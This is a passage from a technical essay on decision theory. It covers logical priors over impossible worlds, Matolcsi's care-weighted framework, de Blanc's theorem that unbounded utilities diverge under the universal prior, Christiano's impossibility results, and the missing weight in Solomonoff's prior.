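Neither version gives any weight to an impossible world, so Demski's prior is as logically omniscient as ordinary probability theory. Once the theory includes the axioms of arithmetic, "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is a 7" has a probability of 0 or 1, and the bet is again worth −1 or 11.

Nobody can run the exact version, though. A computer could check whether a list of sentences leads to a contradiction within a million steps, but no program can always tell whether one will ever appear. In a 2009 message, *prior over assertions*, Demski had already noted that this makes logical priors harder to handle than Solomonoff's universal prior. The only obstacle with the universal prior is that some programs never halt, while a prior over logical statements must also deal with inconsistency.

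His 2012 paper gives a way to approximate the prior. To estimate the probability of A, a program adds random sentences to a theory, spending a time t looking for a contradiction after each one. If it finds a contradiction, it removes the latest sentence. It continues until the theory includes A or its negation, records which, then increases t and starts again with an empty theory. The share of runs that end with A converges to the exact probability. At any finite t, some of the theories contain contradictions that the program has not found, and these theories are the impossible worlds. Their total weight falls towards zero as t grows.

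So the bettor's 10% can exist only in the approximation. If the proof search has time to establish that exactly one of the ten sentences about the digit is true, but not to calculate the digit, each sentence has a probability of about 1/10, provided that the ten are equally long and nothing else distinguishes them. Once t is large enough to calculate the digit, the probabilities of the nine false sentences drop to zero. The weight of an impossible world therefore depends on the proof search as well as on the simplicity of its sentences, and two programs that approximate the same prior can assign it different weights.

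Demski regards this behaviour as a partial answer to the problem of logical omniscience. If the proof of a statement is too long to find in time t, the approximation treats it like a statement with no proof and assigns it a probability based on how well it fits the evidence. For example, a claim about all whole numbers tends to become more probable as the program verifies it for more numbers, even if a proof exists that the program can't find in time.

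The same limitation appears in other work. In *Uniform Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) wanted probabilities for the outputs of computations that would take too many resources to run, and these probabilities also have to come from approximations to a coherent distribution. *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* likewise points out that any real gambler must use a computable approximation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a forced choice between an uncomputable distribution and an inconsistent one. The inconsistent one looks better for an agent that is not omniscient, but then no hypothesis in the agent's prior is correct, because no computable distribution agrees with all the consequences of arithmetic.

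### Short names and late predictions

The main reason for using the universal prior was that it learns. Demski's prior seems to lose much of this ability.

Hahn describes a problem that Paul Christiano first raised and that participants discussed at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. If an agent learns that exactly 90% of 10¹⁰⁰ numbered, logically unrelated statements are true, it should be about 90% confident in any particular one. Under Demski's prior, the statements with short descriptions tend to come up first, and the process in effect settles each of them by a fair coin toss. After about 2 × 10⁹⁹ statements, it reaches the limit of 10⁹⁹ false ones and must make the remaining 8 × 10⁹⁹ true. The overall share is right, but a statement with a short description still has a probability of about 0.5.

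This is a problem for the reasoning that makes 10% a sensible guess for a digit of pi, because that guess relies on a statistical pattern. The position 10¹⁰⁰ also has a very short description, so it is a position where the prior would fail to reflect the pattern. The workshop's most promising idea was to change what the agent learns, from "90% of these statements are true" to "a statement drawn at random, with short ones favoured, is true with probability 90%". The language would then need a way to refer to the weights themselves, which Hahn thought possible, but he did not present a finished proposal.

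The version with random programs has trouble even with a biased coin. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* considers a coin that comes up "true" 30% of the time, with one sentence for each toss. A program that predicts every toss will eventually get one wrong, and the filter then removes it. On average, the surviving programs of this kind lose a constant fraction of their weight with every toss. For this coin, even the best mixture of them would have only about 2⁻⁸⁸¹ of its weight left after 1,000 tosses. But a program can skip the first 1,000 tosses and start with the next one, which adds only the few bits needed to specify the number 1,000. These programs, whose predictions don't depend on the earlier tosses, soon outweigh those that have predicted every toss correctly. M avoids the problem because its programs must print every bit in order, so they cannot skip any.

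The argument is only a sketch. It compares programs that predict every toss with programs that predict none of the earlier ones, and does not rule out that programs predicting some of the earlier ones could make the prior work. The post describes this as very unlikely, because a group of programs can learn only by making predictions that eliminate its worse members, and each prediction reduces the group's weight. It adds that a similar argument probably applies to Demski's original version. *Embedded Agency* argues more broadly that updating a prior over mathematics on whatever one proves does not capture mathematical intuition very well unless someone restricts the domain and designs a sensible prior for it.

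## Choosing the weights without a formula

The universal prior depends on the choice of a universal machine, and Demski's logical prior depends on the choice of a grammar. Mathematics doesn't determine either choice. Perhaps no formula gives the right weights, and people should choose them the way they choose their other values. One reason to think so is that weights based on program length can conflict with how much people care about each world.

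### One disorderly event

In 2014 Fallenstein, writing as Benya, asked readers to imagine that a bell rings and a voice tells everyone on Earth that every mathematically possible experience happens, and that none is more real than any other. Apart from this event, the imagined world is as orderly as ours.

A program for such a world must contain the ordinary laws of physics plus an instruction to break them once, in front of people. If the instruction takes 100 bits, the world has about 10⁻³⁰ of the weight of the same world without the voice. Fallenstein cared less about the world with the voice, but by a far smaller factor. Humans find "one obviously disorderly event" a simple idea, however many bits it takes to program.

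Fallenstein thought that the voice's message was probably true, but that more would be at stake if it were false, because it would then matter a great deal which experiences really happen. So he considered acting as if the message were false until something plainly disorderly happened, and as if it were true from then on.

Suppose the message has a 90% chance of being true. Acting on the truth is worth 1 if the message is true and 6 if it is false, and disorderly events never happen if it is false. Acting as if the message is true from the start has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Fallenstein's plan has an expected value of 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, plus whatever it gains in disorderly worlds if the message is true. With weights based on program length, that gain is practically nothing, so the plan is worse. But if 40% of a person's care goes to worlds with one disorderly event, the gain is 0.9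 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the plan is better at 0.96, which fits Fallenstein's intuition that it is a good plan.

A commenter pointed out that a voice with the opposite message would be just as strange, so the words are hardly evidence of anything. The commenter would have guessed that the voice was a hallucination or a prank. Fallenstein agreed that the wording made no difference. The objection requires only an event that clearly breaks the usual order, and people we still care about who live through it.

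Garrabrant offered a different explanation of the intuition. He spreads care evenly over input strings, and a huge number of them produce the same simple world. People may feel that the millionth copy of a good thing adds less than a new good thing would, and this would shift their care towards complex worlds. Garrabrant suspected that the feeling comes from living inside one world and doesn't carry over to worlds that never interact. Fallenstein replied that his point had nothing to do with copies. He regarded a world with one strange event as "pretty simple".

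Dai went further in his comment, saying it was quite possible that the universal prior is "just a distraction from finding the ultimate solution". He guessed that progress depends on first understanding what it means for people to have particular values, since nobody is born with a utility function, and what it means to say that they should have certain values.

### Can a change of values rescue any theory?

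If people may choose their weights, they can presumably choose weights that fit whatever they already believe. This was the point of kokotajlod's orbiting teapot. He concluded that if suitable values can make believers in almost any theory behave normally, normal behaviour is no evidence for the theory that all possible worlds exist equally and we happen to care more about the simple ones.

He added an example about a scientific dispute. Suppose people learn to calculate what different simplicity priors predict, and two camps expect different results from a huge particle collider. If the priors only express what each camp cares about, their dispute is ethical, and running the collider cannot settle it. The camp whose expected result does not occur can conclude that it lives in a more complicated world than it had hoped, and that it never predicted otherwise.

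Garrabrant accepted that, from a neutral standpoint, favouring simple worlds is no different from favouring worlds with a teapot. He compared the matter to killing. He thinks killing is bad, but he doesn't think his opinion makes it bad. Simple worlds are likewise more important from his point of view, and if he changed his mind, "they would not stop being more important".

This explains how someone can hold caring weights sincerely and still think that the teapot believer has gone wrong. It doesn't answer the point about evidence, and kokotajlod still thought that explaining normal behaviour so easily counted against the theory, though he allowed that there might be other reasons to accept it. But the collider example is less damaging than it looks. If both camps use universal priors and some computable distribution describes the results, Solomonoff's theorem implies that their bets on later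 experiments will converge, even if neither camp ever admits a mistake.

### Matolcsi's proposal

David Matolcsi takes the freedom to choose weights much further than Garrabrant. In *Probabilities are not the right concept* he describes several problems that he thinks affect every formal prior. One is the familiar problem of choosing a universal machine, since on some machines "Bigfoot is in the next room" has a very short program. Formal priors also tend to assume that the world is computable. Matolcsi borrows an example from Dai in which trustworthy aliens report having a device that can always tell whether a program will halt. No computable universe contains such a device, so a prior limited to computable universes gives the report no chance of being true. A third problem is that advanced civilisations might simulate many people at turning points in history, so a formal prior's forecast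 of rain could depend on why somebody would run such a simulation.

Matolcsi's *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026) proposes a replacement called Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care. An agent does not have a single weighting of worlds. It has a collection of distributions over worlds and over moments within them, and each distribution has a weight for how much the agent cares about it. The value of an action a is

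V(a) = Σ wᵢ × Uᵢ(a), summed over all the distributions i.

Here wᵢ is the weight of distribution i, and the weights add up to 1. Uᵢ(a) is the expected utility of action a under that distribution, and it is at most 1.

In Matolcsi's example, one distribution covers every point in space and time, with later moments counting 1% less for each billion years since the Big Bang. If its weight is 2%, filling the whole universe with joy would achieve 2% of everything the agent wants, and an action that raised the distribution's score from 0.002 to 0.003 would add 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002 to the total. If the agent learns that it can never influence more than a tiny part of space, it has to give up on this 2% and focus on its other distributions. If it learns that there are a hundred times as many stars as it thought, the weight stays at 2%.

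Matolcsi gives only about 0.1% of his care to distributions based on mathematical simplicity. The rest goes to what he calls "mystical" distributions, which use all sorts of human concepts. One ranks universes by how dramatic they are and gives 1/2 to the most dramatic, 1/4 to the next, and so on. Others favour the best moments in the best worlds, or the worst moments, to make them a little less bad. He thinks starting with a preference for simple worlds is cheating, because simplicity only became appealing after people had seen how well simple physical laws work. He would rather start with everything that sounds appealing and use experience to narrow it down.

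### How he ends up acting for simple worlds

Matolcsi estimates that nearly all of his influence on what he cares about is in ordinary, simple-looking worlds, so starting this way need not lead to very odd behavior.

| What he takes into account | Share belonging to the mystical distributions |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 99.9% |
| The world seems to run on simple laws | 20% |
| He lives at a time that seems crucial for the future | 10% |
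| He has little idea what would help the mystical distributions | 1% |

The first drop accounts for most of the reduction. The most dramatic worlds would probably have dragons in them, and Matolcsi sees none. His choices can still matter in those worlds, but only if something peculiar is true, such as that a god in a dramatic world raises its heirs in plain ones. He thinks such a god has no more reason to favour simple physics than he has, so he gives this kind of story the same 0.1%. He then divides that by four because the story is so unnatural. His influence through the mystical distributions is therefore 99.9% × 0.1% × 1/4, or about 0.025%, compared with 0.1% through the simple ones, so the mystical distributions account for a fifth of his total influence.

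The result depends on the two figures being equal, and hardly at all on the 0.1% itself, because it appears on both sides. If both figures were 10%, the mystical share would still be about 18%. A commenter asked why the two quantities should be related, and Matolcsi replied that both depend on how strange it is to put a special value on simple physics. That is a reasonable guess, but the result depends heavily on it. If the chance of the peculiar story were 10% while his care for simplicity stayed at 0.1%, the mystical share after the first step would be 96%. Even if the later steps cut the odds by as much as they do in his version, the final share would be about half.

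Another commenter asked what kind of update this was, since Matolcsi had given up on probabilities for such questions. Matolcsi answered with a policy of getting a sword if you have seen a lot of dragons and not getting one if you haven't. This is again updateless choice, because the policy is good both for worlds with dragons and for worlds without them, and seeing no dragons only determines which half of it he follows.

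He says his numbers are more or less made up, and he doesn't think the remaining 1% calls for anything drastic. Since he can't tell what a god in a dramatic world might want, the best he can do is become wiser and kinder. In practice, he thinks he should perhaps call his grandparents a bit more often.

### What the freedom gains and what it costs

The proposal needs no universal machine, and because every score has a limit, no distribution can dominate the sum through an enormous payoff. It also lets Matolcsi reject some absurd results of measuring importance by description length. A civilisation that built the biggest obelisk in the universe would be easy to point to, so a formal weighting would make its moments count for more, but Matolcsi doesn't care about the obelisk. People could also write out the program for a world they liked and copy it across the galaxies, giving that world a shorter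 description and more weight. Matolcsi thinks any exact formula will be open to such tricks.

He loses a standard by which someone's weights could be wrong. In *Probabilities are not the right concept* he insists that a person who gives a 50% chance to Bigfoot being in the next room must be mistaken in some important sense. But this person could explain that half of their care goes to worlds where Bigfoot is there. An empty room won't change their mind, since they can care just as much about worlds where Bigfoot is behind the next door. *PSA* calls caring weights "a bit unmotivated" for the similar reason that our probabilities should not depend entirely on our preferences.

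Matolcsi has some rules of thumb. Broad distributions should get more weight than narrow ones, and if he cuts a distribution in two, the parts should together weigh less than the whole. A distribution made up of worlds with Bigfoot next door is narrow and weird, so it would get very little weight. These rules look like a preference for simplicity measured in human concepts instead of bits, and they fit Fallenstein's intuition about the disorderly event rather well. But each person decides what counts as weird. Matolcsi admits that he could adjust the weights in a puzzle until he got the answer he wanted. He would like to see whether other people who use the framework reach the same conclusions on new puzzles; agreement would at least show that the judgements are not just his own.

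### Caring about what cannot exist

The framework doesn't exclude impossible worlds, and one of Matolcsi's examples may contain some. Two theories each describe a million worlds, one for each value of a physical constant from 1 to 1,000,000. All of these worlds can support life under theory A, but only one can under theory B. Matolcsi remarks that the difference might be due to physical "or even logical" laws. If it is due to logical laws, one of the theories describes something impossible.

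He thinks a difference this deep justifies giving each theory its own distribution, alongside a broad one that covers both. Considering only inhabited worlds, he gives the broad distribution ten times the weight of either of the others. Almost all the inhabited worlds in the broad distribution belong to theory A, so theory B ends up with about 1/12 of the weight. If he had simply counted inhabited worlds, theory B would have had about one part in a million.

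Matolcsi would not give separate distributions to the two results of a coin toss, because the difference is too mundane. He doesn't discuss digits of pi, which are as mundane as coin tosses but are settled by logic. If we treat the bettor's digit like a toss, it falls within some broader distribution, which must already divide its weight among the ten possible digits. The framework doesn't determine how. It permits a tenth of the weight on 7, which makes the bet worth 0.2, and also a twentieth, which makes it worth 0.05 × 11 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.4. Experience helped with the dragons, but it won't help here because the bettor will never see the digit.

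*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* also leaves open how much an agent should care about each of several theories, some of which may be inconsistent. One might be ordinary arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even", and another the same with "odd". To estimate the utility of each action, the agent samples random proofs from each theory, with probabilities that depend on their length. If it cares equally about both theories, the simplest version of the agent will accept a straight bet on the digit without calculating it. The notes correct this by letting the agent choose which program to run next, including one that calculates the digit. Slepnev suggests that the agent's creator could supply these weights for the theories, but this doesn't fill the gap, since *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* calls them arbitrary.

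Most of us would pay a penny to protect our families in case a far digit of pi is even, and another penny in case it is odd, although one of these cases can't happen. It seems more likely that we would pay because we don't know the digit than because we care about impossible cases, since we would stop paying for the even case as soon as we learned that the digit was odd. The best reason for putting a tenth of the weight on 7 is that each digit has appeared about equally often so far. This is also about knowledge. It is a reason to believe something about the digit, and someone can ignore it when deciding what to care about without breaking any of Matolcsi's rules.

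## Whether the weighted sum of utilities converges

Matolcsi caps the score of every distribution at 1, so his total is always finite. The universal prior imposes no such cap. Long programs have small weights, but some of them lead to enormous utilities, which can grow faster than the weights shrink. Peter de Blanc proved that, as a result, the sum does not converge for any unbounded computable utility function.

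### De Blanc's theorem

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, treats the environment as an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent has tried a few inputs and is considering a new one, k. Its hypotheses include every computable function that fits what it has seen. For each of these functions, a program can compute a positive lower bound on the weight. The universal prior meets this condition because it assigns any function computed by an n-bit program a weight of at least about 2⁻ⁿ.

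The agent's utility depends on the output. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded, meaning that every utility lies between −b and b for some fixed number b. If the function is bounded, the weighted sum also lies between −b and b, because the weights add up to at most 1. Proving that convergence requires boundedness takes three steps.

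1. List all the programs, and let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs outputs on input k. No computable function keeps up with B. Suppose one did, from some point on. Adding a constant to it would give a computable function F that is larger than B everywhere. But a program can make use of its own position in the list, so there is a program at some position p that outputs F(p). Then B(p) is at least F(p), which contradicts the assumption.

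2. Turn each program into a hypothesis that pays well. On inputs the agent has already tried, the hypothesis repeats the known outputs. On any other input, it runs the program on k to get a number N, then searches for an output whose utility is at least N in size, and returns that output. If the program halts, the search succeeds, because the utility function has no limit.

3. Compare these utilities with the weights. A program can calculate a lower limit for the weight of each new hypothesis, so 1 divided by that limit grows at a computable rate. B overtakes it infinitely often. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore have a utility at least as large as 1 divided by their weight, and each of them adds a term of size 1 or more. A series with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

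Diminishing returns do not keep the sum from diverging unless utility approaches a limit. For example, a utility function equal to the logarithm of an agent's wealth is still computable and unbounded, so the theorem applies.

### The longest-running machines

The terms can grow suddenly, as an example with Turing machines shows. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, following rules for each of its internal states. Suppose, for each n, the machines with n states and two symbols equally share a total weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and a machine's utility is the number of steps it runs before halting, or 0 if it never halts.

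A five-state machine has ten table entries with 24 options each, so 24¹⁰ machines, or about 63 trillion, share a total weight of 1/32. The bbchallenge Collaboration (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved that the longest run of any five-state machine that halts is 47,176,870 steps. A machine that runs this long contributes only about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ to the sum.

With six states there are 28¹² machines, and each has a weight of about 7 × 10⁻²⁰. Nobody knows the longest run, but bbchallenge's *BB(6)* lists the records since 1964. Multiplying some of them by the weight gives these contributions:

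| Date of the record | Steps before halting | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| November 1964 | 436 | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| January 1990 | about 8.7 × 10¹⁵ | about 0.0006 |
| July 2000 | over 5.3 × 10⁴² | over 3 × 10²³ |
| June 2025 | over 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10 | almost as large as the number of steps |

In this notation, 10↑↑n is a tower of n tens, each the exponent of the one below. A tower of about eight tens gives the height of a second tower, and the value of that second tower gives the height of a third, which is the latest record. Dividing such a number by 15 billion billion makes no noticeable difference to it. Even the 2022 record, which new machines beat twice in June 2025, has more digits than there are atoms in the cosmos (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The latest record still stood at the end of October 2026, when 1,303 six-state machines remained unclassified.

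Someone who estimated the sum in 1990 from the best machines then known would have thought that six-state machines contributed almost nothing. Any later estimate could be wrong in the same way, because the longest run of a halting n-state machine grows faster with n than any computable function. Weights that fall much faster, such as 1/(10↑↑n), would only delay the divergence.

### Agents that act over time

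*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents like AIXI, which act and observe in turn. Such an agent chooses a policy, and its utility depends on the infinite sequence of its perceptions. The utility function no longer has to be computable, as long as a program can read the beginnings of these sequences and guarantee ever larger amounts of utility, without limit. The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If a program can also guarantee ever larger losses, it is always undefined.

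The proof uses environments whose output doesn't depend on the agent's actions. Each one reproduces the observations so far and then delivers a fixed sequence of perceptions with vast utility. The agent's observations can't rule out these environments, because they correctly predict everything it has seen, and updating never lowers the weight of a hypothesis that gave the evidence probability 1. An agent that has watched an orderly world for a billion years therefore has the same problem as one that has just started.

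Adding up only the differences between policies cancels out these environments, since they treat every policy alike, but it doesn't cancel out environments that depend on what the agent does. It takes only a few more bits to describe an environment that delivers its prize if the agent's next action is "left" and something dull otherwise, and another that does the same for "right". By the same reasoning as before, the differences include infinitely many terms of at least 1 and infinitely many of at most −1.

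### Changing what utility depends on

De Blanc suggests several ways to avoid the result. One is to drop the assumption that utility depends on perceptions. He considers this assumption questionable and compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of family and friends rather than the family and friends themselves.

Caring about the world itself is more sensible, but it doesn't make the sum finite. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* makes a similar argument about whole universes. The argument uses a program for each whole number m, with all past observations written into it so that it fits the evidence automatically. The program calculates a large number and then produces a universe with that much value. Specifying m takes about log₂ m bits, so the program's weight is roughly a constant divided by m. If the mth universe is worth 2ᵐ, the sum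 includes a constant times 2ᵐ/m for every m, so the sum is infinite. This holds even if the agent doesn't value sheer numbers of people, as long as some universes have provably large utilities, because a program can search for those universes and run them.

Another suggestion is to use an uncomputable utility function. Uncomputability alone is not enough to make the sum converge, since the number of steps before halting is already uncomputable, because no program can always tell that a machine will run forever. De Blanc gives the example of an agent whose utility is the Kolmogorov complexity of what it perceives (the length of the shortest program that prints it). He notes that the agent's expected utility is then finite even though its utility is unbounded.

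That is correct for the weights in his illustration, where each program in a list has half the weight of the one before. But for universal weights of the form 2^(−K), the sum is infinite. For each length ℓ, there are worlds that start with an arbitrary string of ℓ bits and then contain only zeros. Specifying ℓ takes at most about 2 log₂ ℓ bits, so together these worlds weigh at least a constant times 1/ℓ². Most of them have a complexity of about ℓ, so they contribute at least roughly a constant times 1/ℓ, and the sum of 1/ℓ over all lengths is infinite.

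Few people would want to avoid the theorem this way, even where it works. It requires a utility function for which no program can guarantee utilities above some fixed level. Someone who wants more years of life or more happy people does not have such a utility function, because years and people are easy to count.

### Ranking gambles without a finite sum

An agent might accept that its totals are infinite and look for another way to rank its options. Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) shows that this is difficult. Christiano assumes only preferences between lotteries, not a utility function. He supposes a baseline outcome X₀ and a sequence of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₄ and so on, each more than twice as good as the last. An even chance of X₀ or X₂ is then better than X₁ for certain, and the same holds for each later pair of neighbors in the sequence. He also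 assumes dominance, which means that replacing every prize in a lottery with something better makes the lottery better.

Now suppose a lottery gives a 1/2 chance of X₀, a 1/4 chance of X₁, a 1/8 chance of X₂, and so on. If we replace each prize Xₙ with an even chance of X₀ or Xₙ₊₁, every prize improves, so the new lottery should be better. But its chance of X₀ is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, its chance of X₁ is half of 1/2, or 1/4, its chance of X₂ is half of 1/4, or 1/8, and so on. These are the same chances as before, so the lottery would have to be better than itself.

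The problem is worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose a lottery has prizes worth 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Their contributions to the expected utility are 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.6875 and so on, growing in size. If we pair the first with the second and the third with the fourth, every pair is negative, so the lottery looks worse than nothing. If we leave the first on its own and pair the second with the third, every group is positive, so it looks better than nothing. To avoid accepting both of these contradictory conclusions, an agent has to allow that a mixture of lotteries that are all worse than nothing might not be worse than nothing.

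One commenter, evidently Garrabrant, pointed out that the universal prior always contains a lottery of this kind. A short program can toss a coin until it lands heads and, if this takes n tosses, search for an outcome worth at least 2ⁿ. The expected utility is at least 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. This is the St. Petersburg paradox. The program has positive weight in the mixture, so its weighted contribution is also infinite.

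In *Evaluating the Infinite*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) gives divergent sums values among the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers with infinite and infinitely small ones. If 1 + 1 + 1 + … has the value ω, then 2 + 2 + 2 + … has the value 2ω, so doubling every prize improves a gamble even though both totals are infinite. Ord argues that this undermines a common reason for insisting on bounded utility.

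Ord's hyperreal method works well for sums with a natural order, but the programs in the universal prior don't have one. Adding up the St. Petersburg game toss by toss gives ω, while adding it up one utility level at a time, as Ord does, gives about log₂ ω, which is infinitely smaller. Sums that swing between positive and negative are harder still. The value of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … is either −ω/2 or ω/2 + 1/2, depending on an arbitrary choice in how the hyperreals are set up, so Ord treats its sign as indeterminate. An agent comparing "left" with "right" could face the same problem, since the difference between those policies includes huge positive and negative terms. Christiano also notes that extending the real numbers removes none of his contradictions.

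### Fewer hypotheses, or a penalty on influence

De Blanc also suggests leaving out some computable environments. A commenter on Christiano's results proposed a physical reason to do so. If data has a maximum density and the part of the universe we can affect is finite, there are only finitely many possible outcomes, and one of them is the best.

Giving no weight to larger universes makes the sum finite, but it loses one of the universal prior's main attractions, because the agent could never come to believe in a larger universe, whatever it observed. Matolcsi criticised priors limited to computable universes for the same reason. A milder proposal is to allow infinitely many outcomes but only finitely many in any one decision. Christiano doubts that the restriction makes sense. If a child may one day face infinitely many different decisions, the parents' choices about how to raise the child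 could affect all of them, so the parents already face infinitely many outcomes.

We could reduce the weights of hypotheses instead of excluding them. In a comment, Garrabrant defends unbounded utilities as long as extremely good and bad events are unlikely enough. The universal prior doesn't make them unlikely enough by itself, because "3^^^3 happy people" is a short description of an immense number. It would need what the commenters call a leverage penalty, which lowers the weight of hypotheses in which the agent has vast influence.

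For example, we could divide each hypothesis's weight by 1 + S, where S is the difference between the best and worst utility the agent could achieve if the hypothesis were true. If we measure utility from the worst result under each hypothesis, then each contributes at most its original weight, so the sum is at most 1.

If S is 10¹⁰⁰, the penalty is about 332 bits, which the agent could make up by seeing the hypothesis correctly predict 332 fair coin tosses. If S is 3^^^3, the number of bits is itself a tower of trillions of 3s, so an agent whose choices really did matter that much could never gather enough evidence to believe it.

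Christiano also objects that if one pivotal decision can affect 3^^^3 people, there could also be 3^^^3 people in ordinary situations, each choosing a sandwich by similar reasoning. Their choices are correlated, so the stakes of choosing a sandwich are just as vast, although nobody has special influence. A penalty on special influence doesn't reduce the weight of such worlds. A penalty on all large stakes would, but it would require the agent to be almost certain from the start that it doesn't live in a very large universe. Christiano thinks his own uncertainty about the number of happy people already resembles a St. Petersburg game, and it is hard to see why he should have been so sure that the universe was small.

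### Accepting a limit

The remaining option is a bounded utility function, which de Blanc suggests may be the simplest. Wyeth and Hutter adopt a similar restriction so that their version of AIXI has a best policy. They require its utility function to be continuous, meaning that histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. When there are finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, every continuous utility function is bounded.

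Bounded utility alone doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent that first takes a certain action at step t gets a reward of 1 − 1/t. The reward never exceeds 1, so all the sums are finite. But waiting one more step is always better than acting now, and an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Requiring the utility function to be continuous rules out this case.

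The main drawback of a limit on utility is that it changes the agent's preferences even in ordinary finite cases. Ord objects that the value of an extra happy life must then depend on how many others there are. Suppose n happy lives are worth n/(n + 10¹⁰). Ten billion lives are then worth 1/2, and any number of lives is worth less than 1. An agent sure of ten billion lives would therefore refuse any gamble with an even chance of losing them all, however many lives it might win.

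Some people would rather keep their unbounded utilities. A commenter on Christiano's results quotes an older remark that "the utility function is not up for grabs", from someone who loves life without upper limit. Christiano accepts that unboundedness is a claim about preferences, so it is not clear that anyone can reject it. Another commenter doubts that people who say they have unbounded utilities make decisions that way. Even those who sincerely want to have to give up something else, such as dominance, and they can't use the universal prior in an expected-utility sum unless no program can check their utility function.

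A very high limit would solve only part of the practical problem, because small chances of reaching it could still determine every decision. Christiano is not too worried about this. He thinks that if some outcome were worth 3^^^3, a reasonable way to pursue it would be to keep one's options open, find out what is going on, and stay sane.

### Worlds that only assert their value

Fallenstein's sum over impossible worlds is finite by design, since it covers finitely many physical worlds, each with finitely many possible utilities. To see whether impossible worlds could keep the sum from converging without those limits, suppose that every finite description, including contradictory ones, has a weight based on its length and counts for whatever utility it specifies.

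If utility has no limit, the sum already diverges over the possible worlds. Adding impossible worlds can't make it converge, and it makes the terms grow faster. A program has to compute the utility it produces, so no program much shorter than the busy beaver champion with 10¹⁰⁰ states can produce as much utility as that champion has steps, but a description can specify that much utility in one sentence.

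They can also turn a finite sum into an infinite one. Suppose the agent has restricted its possible worlds so that none is worth more than 10²⁰⁰. The sum over those worlds is finite. Now add a description for each whole number m in which accepting the bet on pi is worth 10↑↑m. If the description takes 100 + 2 log₂ m bits, it contributes

2⁻¹⁰⁰ × (10↑↑m)/m².

For m = 2 this is about 2 × 10⁻²¹, but for m = 3 it is a number with about ten billion digits. The $0.20 that made the bet attractive no longer matters, and similar descriptions make declining the bet infinitely valuable too. Restricting the possible worlds made the original sum finite, but it has no effect on worlds that are merely described as having a high utility.

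Removing contradictions helps only partly. If the agent can prove that nothing is worth more than 10²⁰⁰, it can quickly delete the descriptions that most plainly contradict this. But a search for contradictions up to a certain length never examines longer sentences, and infinitely many of those assert enormous utilities. Fallenstein's construction excludes them because its list of utilities is finite.

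A bounded utility function also solves the problem, provided the agent applies the limit itself. Suppose utility can never exceed 1. An unfiltered description can contradict this mathematical fact like any other, so the agent has to count every asserted utility above 1 as 1, or calculate utilities in a way that can't exceed 1, as the digit-by-digit method in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction* does. If the agent also stops utilities from falling below 0, and the weights add up to no more than 1, the total over all descriptions, possible and impossible, lies between 0 and 1.

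## Whether the universal prior is a proper distribution over all worlds

With bounded utilities, the sum is finite as long as the weights add up to no more than 1. But the weights in a probability distribution have to add up to exactly 1, and those in the universal prior add up to less. The prior also gives no weight to worlds that no program can generate. Either the missing weight or the missing worlds can change what an agent should do.

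### Why weight goes missing

A string's weight should equal the combined weight of its continuations, but under the universal prior it is always larger. Hutter explains that some programs print the string and then either halt or run forever without printing anything else. These programs count towards the string's weight but not towards that of any continuation.

No algorithm can find and remove every program whose output stops after finitely many bits. Suppose a program prints 00, runs a six-state Turing machine until it halts, and then prints zeros forever. If the machine never halts, the output ends at 00, and for some six-state machines nobody yet knows whether they halt. Wyeth and Hutter describe the same difficulty for the mixture form of the prior. A program can list every hypothesis in the class, but no algorithm can tell which of them are proper probability distributions.

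Solomonoff fixed this by rescaling the predictions at every step so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to 1. There are other ways to rescale them, and the choice can matter. For example, a machine might have three programs. Program A has weight 1/2, prints a single 0 and stops. Program B has weight 1/4 and prints zeros forever. Program C also has weight 1/4 and prints ones forever. Before seeing any symbols, an agent can take a bet that gains 1 if the sequence begins with 00 and loses 2 if it begins with any other pair.

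| What happens to A's weight | B and C then weigh | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| It stays with A, and the bet is void if the sequence ends | 1/4 and 1/4 | −1/4 |
| We remove A and rescale the rest | 1/2 and 1/2 | −1/2 |
| We rescale at every step, as Solomonoff did | 3/4 and 1/4 | 1/4 |

The agent should accept only under Solomonoff's method, which includes A when predicting the first 0 and then gives all the weight to B, the only program still running. Wyeth and Hutter don't think there is a canonical way to redistribute the missing weight.

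Hutter notes that Solomonoff's rescaled version keeps dominance, but programs can no longer approximate its values from below and can approach them only through estimates that may go down as well as up.

A prior that a program can approximate from below cannot both dominate all computable probability distributions and have weights that add up to exactly 1. If the weights of all strings of a given length did add up to 1, the program could also find an upper limit for any string's weight by subtracting its lower limits for the other strings of that length from 1. With limits on both sides, it could calculate every weight as accurately as we liked, and Hutter proves that no prior with this property dominates all computable probability distributions.

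### Death or ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter consider two ways to interpret the missing weight. One takes each hypothesis literally, so the missing weight is the probability that the history ends, an event other authors have called death. The other treats the missing weight as ignorance, meaning that the history continues but the hypothesis makes no further predictions about it.

Their extension theorem makes the first interpretation precise. If the empty string has weight 1, there is exactly one probability distribution P, over finite and infinite histories together, that satisfies

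ν(x) = P(the history ends at x or at some continuation of x) + P(the history begins with x and never ends).

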